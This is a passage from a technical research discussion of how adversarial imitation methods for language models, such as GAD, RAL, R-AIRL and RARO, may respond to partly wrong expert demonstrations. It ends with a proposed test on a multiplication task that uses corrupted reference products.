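No published experiment appears to have measured how these methods perform when some of the demonstrations are wrong. Cai and colleagues took their Countdown demonstrations from GPT-5 and discarded puzzles it could not solve. Fanconi and colleagues corrupted expert reasoning, but only to provide labelled bad examples. The closest evidence is a test in which GAD beat fine-tuning in seven of eight comparisons with a weaker teacher, Qwen2.5-14B. However, that test used a teacher that was slightly worse overall,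 rather than a mixture of good and bad demonstrators.

In theory, the two-action example applies to RAL. If one reference answer in five is wrong and the model can make the same kinds of mistakes, an ideal judge pushes the model towards being right 80% of the time, even if it was already right more often.

The other two methods should react differently when the expert's answer is wrong. R-AIRL labels correct reasoning as a bad example. RARO could instead reward a correct answer more, because a critic that has learned to associate experts with correct answers may pick the policy's answer as the expert's, which raises its reward from 0.6 to 1. This would help only with occasional mistakes, because the critic would learn to associate regular mistakes with the expert.

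The results from locomotion tasks may not carry over to language models. RIL-Co and UID assume that an untrained agent resembles the bad demonstrators, but a language model is already competent when adversarial training begins. The 14B student scored 50.0 before GAD, against its teacher's 51.7. A pretrained judge may also recognise a wrong product without learning to from the demonstrations, whereas a locomotion discriminator starts with no knowledge of walking.

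Researchers could use Bou and colleagues' multiplication task to test the effect of noisy demonstrations directly. They could replace a known share of the reference products with random numbers, or with the results of a consistent mistake such as forgetting to carry, and then measure accuracy with the exact checker.
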